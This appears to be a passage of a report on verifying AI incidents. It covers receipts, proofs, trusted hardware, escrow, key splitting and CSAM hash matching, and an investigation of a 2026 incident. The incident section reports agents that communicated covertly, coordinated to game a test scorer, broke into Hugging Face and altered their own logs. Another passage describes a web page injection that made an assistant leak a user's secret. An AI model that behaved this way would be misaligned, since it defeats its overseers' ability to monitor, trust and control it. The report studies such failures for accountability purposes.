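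Recording the scores takes about one kilobyte per token even for the largest open models, and it slowed the tested services by 0.3% to 1.0%. Proving an audited answer took 400 to 900 times as long as generating it, so an answer generated in ten seconds would take about 67 minutes to two and a half hours to prove. That would be far too slow to do for every answer, but it would be practical for a reported incident.

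Guo and colleagues designed the system to catch providers that save money by secretly running a cheaper model. They assume that such a provider cheats on at least 10% of requests, because cheating on only a few would save little. If audits detect just 1% of the affected answers they check, about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of catching the provider at least once.

This assumption doesn't fit a dispute over one embarrassing exchange. If a provider misreports the model in one answer per million, even 3,000 perfect audits would have only a 0.3% chance of catching such an answer. The auditor also tests its own questions, so it wouldn't examine the disputed exchange. Random audits provide useful background evidence about a provider's habits, but the regulator would need to order an audit of the particular answer.

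The provider would then have to keep the recorded scores until disputes arise. At one million conversations a day and 500 tokens per conversation, six months of scores would take up about 91 terabytes. Keeping scores only for flagged exchanges would take far less space, at about half a megabyte per exchange.

The recorded scores are also sensitive because they must contain enough information to reproduce every token choice. If a provider deletes the text but leaves the scores in ordinary storage, anyone who obtains them could still recover the answer.

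#### A mark in the scores themselves

The scores may identify a model even without a full re-run. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) shows that the final layers of nearly all current models force each set of scores onto a high-dimensional ellipse whose shape depends on the model's weights. A third party who knows the shape can check one set of scores without seeing the prompt or the rest of the model.

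In tests on four open models, each model's scores lay closer to its own ellipse than to any other model's by several orders of magnitude. The method also distinguished the final version of a model from a slightly earlier version. To forge a set of scores, an outsider would first have to work out the ellipse, and the time this takes with known methods grows with the sixth power of the model's internal width. The researchers recovered the ellipse of a tiny model with a width of 64. At a width of 4,096, the same calculation would take about 69 billion times as long.

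The method would help only if somebody had saved the scores, which don't appear in a screenshot. It also does not protect against a dishonest provider, which knows the shape and could fabricate scores to fit it. The method is better suited to showing that an outsider could not have invented the record.

### Trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor that isolates a program and can prove to outsiders which program it runs. When the program starts, the processor computes a digest of it and signs the digest with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. A verifier compares this digest with the digest of a program somebody has inspected. If the assistant runs inside such an environment and the environment signs the receipts, the verifier can tie each receipt to particular software and weights.

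Guo and colleagues cite an overhead of about 20% on Nvidia's H100 processor. They see the hardware as the greater obstacle, because only certain Nvidia processors offer this protection for AI workloads, and a company that uses other chips would need a costly redesign. The verifier also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever inspected the program. IMMACULATE does not need trusted graphics processors, but its prototype still ran the proofs inside a trusted environment on an Intel processor.

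After an incident, the provider could also load the encrypted transcript and the committed weights into a trusted environment, re-run the comparison, and release only the result. The regulator would learn whether the answer matched the model without anyone reading the answer. The provider would still have to keep the transcript until the comparison is run.

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In the invented case, the proof could show that the committed model, given the committed prompt, produced the answer in the receipt. The regulator could check the proof without seeing the weights, the prompt or the answer, and without trusting a chip manufacturer.

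These proofs are difficult to use because they require so much computation. Guo and colleagues consider existing systems for language models impractical for commercial services because they restrict the calculation to whole numbers, which is inefficient on modern graphics processors. Finlayson and colleagues agree that such proofs greatly increase the computation needed to run the model, though they give much stronger guarantees than their own method. The provider also needs the prompt and answer to construct the proof, so it must either generate one at the time of the exchange or keep the content until somebody asks for one.

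| Method | What someone must keep | Cost | Whom or what the verifier relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed receipt | The user keeps the answer, salt and receipt | A few hundred bytes per answer | The provider's signing key, and its word for the model version |
| Re-running the model | Prompt, settings, seed, weights and a copy of the answer | Roughly one more run, or less with TOPLOC | Whoever performs the run, and early commitments to the inputs |
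| IMMACULATE | Committed weights, and about 1 kilobyte of scores per token | Up to 1% slower service; audits take 400 to 900 times as long as the answer | The auditor, and the hardware or mathematics behind the proof |
| Trusted execution environment | Receipt and the processor's signed digest | About 20% overhead on an H100 | The chip's manufacturer and whoever inspected the program |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Prompt and answer until the proof exists, then the proof | Too high for routine commercial use at present | The proof system, and a correct commitment to the deployed model |

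For the invented case, I would start with signed receipts, which are cheap enough to issue for every answer.

They settle the most likely dispute, which is whether the user altered the text. The regulator can save re-running for cases where the model version matters.

### Valid proofs with false assumptions

A proof about a model can be mathematically correct and still mislead. For example, the provider could answer the user's complaint with a zero-knowledge proof that its model refused 99% of hazardous requests in a safety test, then argue that the screenshot is probably fake.

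The regulator should be wary of this argument because of an attack by Luck and colleagues, in which a provider forged training data to suit a known accuracy test. The proof was sound, but it rested on the false assumption that performance on the test would predict performance in use. They carried out similar attacks on audits of fairness and privacy, and standard statistical comparisons of the training and test data did not expose the forgery.

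They also examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Some of the six papers lacked the detail for a firm verdict but suggested using public test data, which would make their schemes vulnerable. The remedy is to test the model on fresh data independent of both the model and its training data. In practice, the provider should commit to the model before seeing the test.

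The order also matters in incident investigations, because a provider that commits to its weights only after the complaint can commit to a repaired model and truthfully prove that this model doesn't give the hazardous answer. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifiable audits and the verification of model properties among the field's unsolved problems.

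### Accuracy, harm and provocation

In the invented case, the user's copy matches the commitment in the signed receipt, so the regulator knows that the provider's service gave this answer. The match does not show whether the answer is correct. A model can produce confident instructions that would never work, and only a qualified reader can tell these from dangerous ones.

The user may also have provoked the answer. In the extreme case, someone could paste in a hazardous text and ask the assistant to repeat it. The receipt for the output would be genuine even though the user had supplied all the hazardous content. Opening the commitment to the prompt would reveal this, but revealing a jailbreak spread over thirty earlier messages would require disclosing the whole conversation.

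Even the whole conversation may not show why the user asked, because a researcher testing the safeguards and a person planning to use the answer could type the same words.

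## Placing the content with a trusted custodian

A regulator may need an expert to read the hazardous answer months after the model gave it. Neither party to the dispute is a good choice to store the text until then, because the provider could claim to have lost it and the user could leak it. A custodian can instead hold the evidence, or the means to unlock it, in escrow and release it only under agreed conditions. Software buyers have long protected themselves against a vendor's bankruptcy this way, by having a third party hold the program's source code.

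### Who holds the content and who holds the key

The simplest arrangement is for one custodian to hold the readable content. The custodian can check on the first day that the file matches the provider's commitment and can show it to an expert without anyone else's help. But a single burglary or dishonest employee could expose everything. For CSAM, there is little alternative to a custodian, because somebody has to look at the image and only a few organizations may lawfully do so.

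For other content, the custodian can hold only the decryption key while someone else holds the encrypted file. The regulator is a good candidate, since it can't read the file without the key and the provider can't delete the regulator's copy. If the provider kept the only encrypted copy, it could destroy the evidence without the custodian noticing.

The parties can also split the decryption key among several custodians so that none of them can open the file alone.

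| Arrangement | Who can read the content alone | How the evidence could be lost | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| One custodian holds the content | The custodian | The custodian loses the file | CSAM, if the custodian may lawfully hold it |
| One custodian holds the key and the regulator holds the encrypted file | Neither | Either loses its part | Private conversations and most hazardous answers |
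| Five custodians hold shares of the key, any three of which open the file | None of them | Three custodians lose their shares, or the regulator loses the file | The most dangerous answers |

These arrangements ensure that the evidence survives even if the provider would rather it were deleted, but none of them stops the provider from secretly keeping a copy, since it had the transcript to begin with.

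A provider could also deposit a key that doesn't decrypt the file, and nobody would find out until there was a dispute. The custodian should therefore test the deposit when it arrives, using a program that decrypts the file and checks it against the commitments without displaying the text.

### Splitting a key among several custodians

Threshold secret sharing divides a secret into shares so that anyone holding a chosen number of them can recover it, while any smaller number reveals nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979.

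Suppose the secret is the number 5. The person dividing it picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line *y* = 5 + 3*x*. The three custodians receive the heights of the line at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Any two of them can recover the secret, because two points determine a line. Custodians 1 and 3, for example, see that the line rises by 6 over two steps, so its slope is 3. Subtracting 3 from 8 gives the height at *x* = 0, which is the secret, 5.

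A custodian with only one share can't work out the secret, because lines of many different slopes pass through a single point. But with ordinary whole numbers, the share reveals some information about the secret. If the slope is always positive, a custodian who holds 8 knows that the secret is less than 8.

Real schemes avoid this leak by using modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round to zero when they reach a chosen prime. If the prime is 17, the three shares are still 8, 11 and 14, but a fourth would be 0 instead of 17. Each of the 17 possible secrets now fits the first share with exactly one slope, so someone who holds only that share has no reason to prefer any of them. The same method works for a 256-bit key, with a much larger prime.

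To require three shares instead of two, the scheme uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Suppose that five custodians hold shares, that each is available 95% of the time, and that each has a 5% chance of being compromised. If failures are independent, the chance that at least three are available is

10 × 0.95³ × 0.05² + 5 × 0.95⁴ × 0.05 + 0.95⁵ ≈ 99.88%.

If each of the five custodians independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, an attacker has about a 0.12% chance of compromising at least three. A single custodian with the whole key would be available 95% of the time and compromised 5% of the time, so the three-of-five scheme is both more available and more secure. Raising the threshold would improve security but reduce availability, and lowering it would do the opposite.

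| Shares needed, out of five | Recovery succeeds | Secrecy fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99.99% | 22.6% |
| 2 | Over 99.99% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 99.88% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 97.7% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 77.4% | 0.00003% |

These figures are too optimistic, because custodians are unlikely to fail independently. They may use the same key-storage software or rent servers from the same cloud company, and a single court may have power over all of them. A 1% chance of a shared flaw that exposes every share would raise the chance that secrecy fails from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Adding a sixth or seventh custodian with the same flaw would not help. It is better to choose custodians that differ in country, software and source of income, such as a university, a law firm and a foreign government's AI institute.

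The whole key also exists when someone splits it and when someone recombines the shares. Anyone who copies it at either point can use it without collecting the required number of shares.

### An escrow agreement

The parties should settle the terms before an incident, while nobody knows whom they will favour. A reasonable agreement for the invented case would have six clauses:

1. **What the provider deposits.** Within 24 hours of deciding to report, the provider deposits the whole encrypted conversation, the reasoning text, the salts and the signed list of commitments. The custodian tests the deposit and signs a receipt for it.
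2. **Who may ask for release.** The regulator may ask, and must state which question it can't answer from the commitments alone. The provider has ten days to object that the request is too broad, but it has no veto.
3. **What the verifier sees.** An expert whom both sides accept reads the answer on the custodian's premises and takes no copy. The regulator receives a written finding on how hazardous the answer is, without the technical details. The expert opens the user's messages only if the regulator has asked whether the user provoked the answer.
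4. **Who is told.** The custodian logs the request before opening anything and notifies the provider. It also notifies the user, unless this would harm a criminal investigation.
5. **When the material is destroyed.** The custodian destroys it a year after the deposit, or 90 days after any dispute ends if that is later. A legal duty to preserve the material overrides both dates.
6. **Who checks the destruction.** Someone who works for neither the custodian nor the provider attends and signs a statement of what they saw.

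The periods are only suggestions. What matters most is that the second clause gives the provider no veto, because a provider that could block release would in practice be the custodian of its own evidence.

#### Destroying the key instead of the file

Deleting every copy of a file is difficult once automatic backups have spread it across many disks. Cryptographic erasure avoids having to find the copies. The file is stored encrypted, and destroying every copy of the key makes all the encrypted copies unreadable at once, provided no unencrypted version remains. Each transcript needs its own key, because destroying a shared key would also erase transcripts the regulator still needs.

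The difficulty then shifts to the key, which may be in the same backups as the file or on the laptop of an engineer who once tested the system. An observer can watch a custodian wipe a device but can't confirm that no other copy exists, so a certificate of destruction is weaker evidence than a matching digest. Hardware that generates a key internally and never exports it reduces the problem, because the observer then has to check only that device.

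Threshold sharing means the user doesn't have to trust every custodian to erase their share. In a three-of-five scheme, the key can't be recovered once any three custodians have destroyed their shares, provided nobody reassembled the key earlier and saved it.

### How Stanford researchers verified images they could not view

The best-documented example of this division of labour involves LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to captioned images on the web. The German non-profit LAION compiled the list, and others used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. People had long suspected that some of the links led to CSAM, but the evidence stayed anecdotal because anyone who looked for proof risked committing a crime.

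Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, investigated the suspicion for the Stanford Internet Observatory. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, he described the method:

- The researchers selected the links that LAION's own software had rated most likely to be unsafe.
- They sent those links to Microsoft's PhotoDNA service, which fetched each image and compared its perceptual hash with those of known abuse images. The researchers' own computers did not download the images.
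- They passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), whose staff could lawfully look at the images. C3P removed false matches and noted cases in which it could not tell the person's age.
- They used the dataset's mathematical descriptions of the confirmed images to find similar ones. This produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates, which they also sent to PhotoDNA.
- They ran unmatched candidates through a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organization, that tries to recognize images nobody has catalogued. C3P received the links with the highest scores.
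- They compared exact digests in LAION's files with a list from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse.

PhotoDNA accepted about five links a second by default. At that rate, checking all 5.85 billion links would have taken about 37 years, so the researchers had to guess which ones to check.

Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* confirms that the researchers viewed no abuse content. The result is persuasive because one group made the accusation and another confirmed it. Outsiders can't easily repeat the confirmation, though, and LAION later pointed out that no third party had rechecked the published number.

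Few organizations can fill C3P's role. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) reports that Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) holds such images under a memorandum with prosecutors. Two Purdue University researchers are deputized as law enforcement officers and view such images in a secure police facility with cameras and controlled entry.

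#### Why the published counts differ

Four different numbers circulated after the study.

| Count | Where it appeared | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 3,226 | 404 Media | All suspected instances, whether or not anyone confirmed them |
| 1,679 | The Verge | "At least" this many illegal images |
| 1,008 | 404 Media | Suspected instances that an outside body validated |
| 2,236 | LAION | Links that LAION removed in 2024, including the 1,008 |

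The largest and smallest Stanford counts are compatible. O'Brien and Hadero (2023), in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*, reported more than 3,200 suspected images, rounding down from 3,226, of which 1,008 had outside confirmation. The other 2,218 were unconfirmed but not necessarily innocent. Some links may have stopped working before C3P could check them, and an exact digest can match a known image even when its link no longer works.

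The figure of 1,679 comes from David's *AI image training dataset found to include child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), and its basis is unclear. Stanford's repository lists seven modifications to the study's entry between December 2023 and April 2024, so the number may come from a different draft or a different category of match and should not be treated as a separate discovery.

LAION (2024) identified 2,236 links by comparing its records with more than 16 million hashes from C3P and the IWF, plus 3,114 from Thiel. C3P's list produced 1,129 matches, the IWF's 18 and Thiel's 1,714. The matches total 2,861 rather than 2,236, presumably because some links matched more than one list. LAION removed the links without opening them.

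LAION describes 2,236 links as a strict upper bound and argues that this refutes claims of many thousands. That goes too far, because the number limits only the material that its partners already knew about and that matched exactly. LAION also suggests that about 1,228 of the links were probably dead, subtracting Stanford's 1,008 live links from the total, but Thiel had not tested every link. Thiel guessed that the true number could be two to five times what he found. About 30% of the links he checked were already dead, so whatever they once led to could no longer be examined.

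Cleaning the dataset meant that anyone with an old copy could compare the two versions and get a list of links to abuse images. LAION dealt with this by removing about 65 million entries at the same time, so that only one removed link in roughly 29,000 had been matched to abuse images. This makes the search harder, though LAION chose the other entries partly because they looked suspicious. A custodian has a similar problem on a small scale, because people can use a detailed list of what it has withheld to work out what to look for.

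### What hash matching misses

A hash list contains only images that somebody has already found and catalogued. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) warns that the absence of a match therefore gives no information about unknown material. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's later check of another dataset had the same limit. Its report, *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, lists nearly 680 known or suspected images among more than 700,000, but the centre did not search for abuse images it had never seen before.

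This is a serious gap for AI incidents, because an image that a model has just generated is normally not on any list. A classifier such as Thorn's may flag the image, but an authorized person still has to look at it and may be unable to tell whether a model generated it. According to 404 Media, the IWF found that trained analysts could not visually distinguish AI-generated abuse images from real ones.

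A clearinghouse can confirm that an image is illegal, but only the provider's records can link it to a particular model. If the provider committed to the image when its model generated it, the clearinghouse can check the reported file against that commitment and send the regulator only the result.

A match can also be wrong. *From Pixels to Prose* (2024) checked a large image collection against PhotoDNA and got 92 matches. The paper considers these probably false alarms because a Google filter had not flagged the same images, but the lack of a flag from one program is weak evidence against a match from another. The images were removed anyway, which was sensible for a dataset, but an investigation would still need to establish whether the matches were correct. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) cites deliberate attacks that disguise an abuse image so that PhotoDNA misses it,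 or alter an innocent image so that it matches.

#### The list is sensitive too

Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, tested whether someone could turn perceptual hashes back into pictures. They trained an image-generating program on 1,000 celebrity photographs paired with their hashes, which took about 86 hours on a graphics card from 2015. Given only the hash of a new photograph, the program produced a rough portrait with recognizable hair, face shape and some of the background. The attack worked on all four hash functions they tried, and they judged the PhotoDNA results arguably the best.

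The portraits were approximate, and a program trained on faces might not do as well on other images. Still, Hawkes and colleagues conclude that people should protect these hashes almost as carefully as the originals. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* raises the possibility that PhotoDNA hashes legally count as CSAM, which would make possessing them illegal. A regulator should therefore leave any perceptual hash with the clearinghouse.

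### Allegation escrows and DNA screening

Victims of sexual assault often hesitate to be the first to accuse someone. In an allegation escrow, a victim deposits a report that stays sealed until another person accuses the same individual. Callisto, an American non-profit, runs such a service. A published design for it uses the same mathematics as the key-splitting example. The software derives a line from the accused person's identity, and each report supplies one point on it. A single point reveals nothing, but a second report about the same person supplies the other point needed to determine the line, which lets a counsellor open both reports.

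AI users could deposit their reports in the same way, and the custodian would open them once three people had described the same failure in the same model. This would suit employees who fear reprisals, and patterns of minor failures that nobody would investigate individually. It would be a bad rule for dangerous answers, because one report of those is enough to justify an investigation. The custodian would also need signed receipts from the provider, because otherwise one person could invent three reports.

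Companies that make DNA to order compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences, but publishing a full list could help someone planning an attack, and customers don't want others to see their research. The SecureDNA screening service scrambles both the order and the list with a secret key split among several servers, then compares the scrambled values. The manufacturer learns whether there is a match without seeing the list, and the service does not see the order.

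A custodian could run a similar list of known hazardous answers, and a provider could ask whether a new answer is on it. The list would miss many hazardous answers, since a model can express the same instructions in many ways. Even DNA screening has this weakness. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft showed that AI tools could redesign toxins so that existing screening software often failed to recognize them. They placed the most sensitive data with IBBIS, an international biosecurity organization that reviews each request for access, instead of publishing it. An AI regulator would need a similar arrangement for hazardous text.

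### Recording every disclosure

The parties to an escrow agreement can't easily tell whether the custodian has looked at the content when it shouldn't have. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem for AI services with a system called CORDE. The assistant runs inside a trusted execution environment, so the provider can't read the conversation. User data can leave the environment only after CORDE has recorded exactly what is leaving, who will receive it and the stated reason. The user can inspect this record afterwards.

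To prevent the provider from hiding an entry, CORDE numbers each user's entries consecutively and signs the latest number. The user's software also guards against a split log by checking that the entries come from the log the assistant writes to.

Shiina and colleagues demonstrated the system with a staged incident. A user gave the assistant a secret and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address, and the assistant obeyed without mentioning it. The user found the secret in CORDE's log and sent the provider a summary that left it out. A second AI agent then read the conversation inside the protected environment and reported that the web page had caused the leak. The provider received this diagnosis without seeing the secret.

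Across 723 test tasks, recording disclosures increased the average time per task by 0.44%, from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds. All 13,402 requests that reached the outside tools had a matching log entry.

An escrow agreement could adopt the rule that nobody opens anything until the log entry exists, but it would need two changes. First, the custodian should record a digest of each disclosure. CORDE records the exact contents, so if an expert read a hazardous answer, the log would gain another copy of it. Second, a person should check any AI agent's account of what it has read. The staged investigation relied on such an account, and a regulator would want it checked before acting on it.

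Shiina and colleagues acknowledge other limits. A provider could record a disclosure in a code that only it understands, although the suspicious entry would remain. The log service also manages the keys to stored conversations, and if too many of its servers crash at once, those conversations become permanently unreadable, which amounts to accidental cryptographic erasure. The software beneath the log can recover from such a crash using shares of a recovery key, but CORDE does not rely on that feature.

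### Breaches, court orders and biased custodians

A custodian that serves a whole industry would accumulate the most dangerous answers that AI systems have produced, which makes it an obvious target. Whether to gather them in one place depends on how harm grows with the size of a leak. Suppose ten providers each keep their own archive, with an independent 2% chance of a breach each year. The chance that at least one leaks in a given year is 18.3% (1 − 0.98^10). A single central archive with the same security would have only a 2% chance of a breach each year, but that breach would expose everything.

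For private conversations, separate archives are usually better because the harm depends largely on how many people a leak exposes. For weapons instructions, one leaked answer may do most of the damage, so a single well-defended archive could be safer, unless attackers try so much harder to breach it that its yearly risk of a leak rises above 18.3%. Dividing the central archive's decryption keys among other organizations is better than either option, because a thief who copied the archive would still have to compromise several of them to read it.

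Court orders are harder to guard against, because a private agreement can't override them. The court that ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations could presumably make a similar order against a custodian within its jurisdiction. Placing key shares in several countries would slow down a legitimate regulator as much as an intrusive order. The agreement should at least require the custodian, where the law allows, to tell the other parties about any order so that they can challenge it before the file is opened.

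Governments can also apply pressure less openly. When Apple proposed in 2021 to scan users' images for known CSAM, a plan it later abandoned, critics objected that a government could press Apple or NCMEC to add other pictures to the list. Outsiders would struggle to detect such an addition because the details of PhotoDNA and NCMEC's database are secret. *Do You See What I See?* (2022) explains that this secrecy makes it harder for offenders to evade detection but also prevents independent audits.

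Payment can bias both custodians and experts. A custodian that providers choose and pay has a reason to interpret release requests narrowly, and an expert whom the regulator always hires may start to overstate danger to keep getting work. An industry-wide fee and random assignment from an approved panel would weaken both incentives. The regulator could also mix test transcripts, whose severity other experts have already assessed, with the real ones to check whether an expert consistently overstates or understates the danger.

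In the invented case, the regulator holds the encrypted transcript and five custodians hold shares of the key. Six months after the report, the regulator asks whether the answer was hazardous. Three custodians supply their shares, an expert reads the text on an isolated computer at one of their offices, and the regulator receives a one-page finding that the answer was accurate and dangerous. The custodians' logs show one authorized opening. However, the expert could assess only what the provider had deposited, and the custodians would not know about any related conversations that remained only in the provider's own systems.

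## Examining the records on the developer's premises

An expert can read one deposited transcript in an afternoon, but an incident involving hundreds of AI agents can produce more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. A developer is also unlikely to hand that much internal material to a custodian. The verifier can instead examine the records at the developer's offices and leave without copies. This allows the verifier to read the content itself, including the reasoning text, and investigate what caused the incident. But the developer decides who comes in, which files they see and, usually, what they may publish.

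The most detailed public example is the investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the findings and the conditions under which the investigators worked. METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour.

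### What the agents did

OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a practice program using one specified flaw. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, so many agents had an impossible task. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but the agents discovered that they could leave messages in an internal store of software packages. Roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way.

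The agents worked together on ways to fool the program that scored the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the right answers but believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check.

### Three investigators and seven questions

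Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between July 29 and August 16. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It estimates that the team used about $400,000 worth.

According to The Indian Express, the investigators could study the agents' logs only while in the building. After the first visit, OpenAI sent them their own half-written draft and some supporting notes so they could finish writing elsewhere.

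The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the main events, in order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the design of the test contribute to their behaviour?

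OpenAI requested the seventh question. The other six resemble questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. Everything else was out of scope, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how good OpenAI's own investigation was.

The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had no access to the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. The other 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

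Encrypting a model that has just attacked another company is a sensible precaution. But because the model was encrypted, the investigators could read what the agents had done but couldn't test what they would have done in slightly different circumstances. Unlike deletion, encryption leaves open the possibility that a later investigator could run the model.

### How 285 transcripts became 1,300

The investigators' evidence changed considerably between visits.

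| Visit | Transcripts | Entries from the message board |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | 1.2 million |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | 1.2 million |

There were far more entries than messages because agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post them.

OpenAI chose the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems. This search was suited to finding the attackers but could easily miss agents that had organized the work or discussed it without taking part. The full set of board entries arrived late on the last day of the first visit. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they couldn't draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how complete the data was.

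On August 3, they sent OpenAI a list of the broader data they wanted and offered to publish without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted, saying it would need substantial extra time to assemble everything, and invited them back to work on the data they already had.

To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators used their second visit to pick 100 messages at random from the board and search the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could match only three of those to an agent. In their second draft, they therefore warned that they might be missing important events.

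OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample of about 300 messages concerning the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for some that the search had missed, it concluded that the 285 transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited the investigators back a third time and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time, OpenAI included every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to July 13, from either model, that contained the message board's address.

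The extra transcripts changed the findings. The investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", a word in many of the messages, referred to a stage of a project, but it was the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the work. Cotra told The Indian Express that the investigators understood some of the most important parts of the agents' organization only on their last day in the building.

The right to publish the limitations probably helped the investigators get the data. OpenAI at first preferred a quick report with a stated gap, but it produced the fuller set of data after the investigators quantified the gap. A verifier who had agreed not to disclose missing data would have had much less influence.

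### Sampling to see what is missing

The investigators repeated the test on the fuller set, with a new random sample of 100 messages written between July 7 and July 13.

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Identified the likely agent, but its transcript ended before the message | 3 |
| Identified the agent, but a system reset had erased that part of its transcript | 2 |
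| Identified the likely agent, but could not find the action | 1 |
| Identified the likely agent, whose automated script apparently sent the message | 1 |
| Could not find the agent | 1 |

The rows add up to 101, although the sample had 100 messages and METR says it identified the agent but not the action in six cases. The breakdown presumably contains an overlap or a small error, which doesn't affect the conclusion. METR concluded that agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts captured only a bit over 90% of it because many had parts missing.

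A verifier can calculate how much a sample like this proves. If a fraction *f* of events is missing from the records, each randomly chosen event has a 1 − *f* chance of being there. The chance that a sample of *n* events shows no gap at all is

(1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 5% of events were missing from the records, the chance of finding every event in a random sample of 100 would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. A verifier who finds all 100 can therefore be fairly confident that less than 5% are missing.

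| Share of events missing | Chance that 100 samples show no gap | Samples needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Practically zero | 9 |
| 10% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |

A very small random sample will usually reveal a large gap. The first 285 transcripts covered only about 30% of the activity, so checking three randomly chosen messages would have revealed the gap about 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³).

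The final sample contained one message whose author the investigators couldn't find. If agents outside the set had written 5% of the messages, the chance of finding at most one such message in 100 would have been about 3.7%. METR's claim of well over 95% is therefore reasonable, though the sample alone can't exclude a figure close to 95%. The estimate for the transcripts' contents is less precise, because finding the exact action for 93 of 100 messages is compatible with coverage from about 86% to 97%.

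Sampling is much worse at finding one missing transcript. If each of 1,200 agents had written the same number of messages and OpenAI had withheld one agent's transcript, a sample of 100 messages would have missed the omission 92% of the time. A verifier needs to check every entry against a complete list to find a single embarrassing omission.

The calculation also assumes that the verifier samples from a list the developer couldn't tailor. OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the copy of the message board. If it had removed the same agent from both, the sample wouldn't have revealed the omission. There is no sign that it did, and Hugging Face's account of the attack is a separate check.

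The sample also could not cover conversations outside the main board. Agents exchanged files through outside services and other parts of the package store as well. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication within the store. The investigators thought the estimate was consistent with what they had seen but did not examine it carefully.

### Logs within the agents' reach

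About 7% of the transcripts contained some output that the agents had altered. Digests computed afterwards would have matched the altered versions, so the program that records an agent's actions has to run on a system that the agent can't change.

The alterations the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones. An earlier automated search for deception had missed all the alterations, and they discovered them only during the third visit.

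The message board raised a similar concern. By July 19, agents had obtained administrator rights on a cluster of computers that ran the package store, so they could probably have edited or deleted messages before OpenAI copied the board on July 20. METR thought it unlikely that they had, since it had seen agents try and fail to delete messages and they had little reason to do so. But it had no transcripts from July 19 and so couldn't check. A developer should copy records like these as soon as it suspects an incident, before the agents have more time to change them.

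The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them from moments when an agent saw the time, for example after asking the computer for the date. In about 139,000 tests against known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the worst estimate was about nine hours off. OpenAI supplied the true times of 20 actions as a further check.

### Using AI to read the evidence

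Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. Suppose the average was only two million, or about 1.5 million words. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for one transcript and 130,000 hours for all 1,300, which is 65 years of full-time work. The investigators had six days, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to do most of the reading.

This worked only because OpenAI provided unusual access. It raised the team's processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. It also had to give the team a version of the model without the filters that block cybersecurity material, because the filters had interfered with the analysis. Other verifiers who use commercial AI models to examine hazardous content will probably have the same problem. The $400,000 in credits works out at about $300 per transcript, and few public agencies would have the full amount available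 at short notice.

The AI analysts made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, much of it hard to follow, and the investigators didn't have time to read the results of some of the searches they had ordered. METR believes a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

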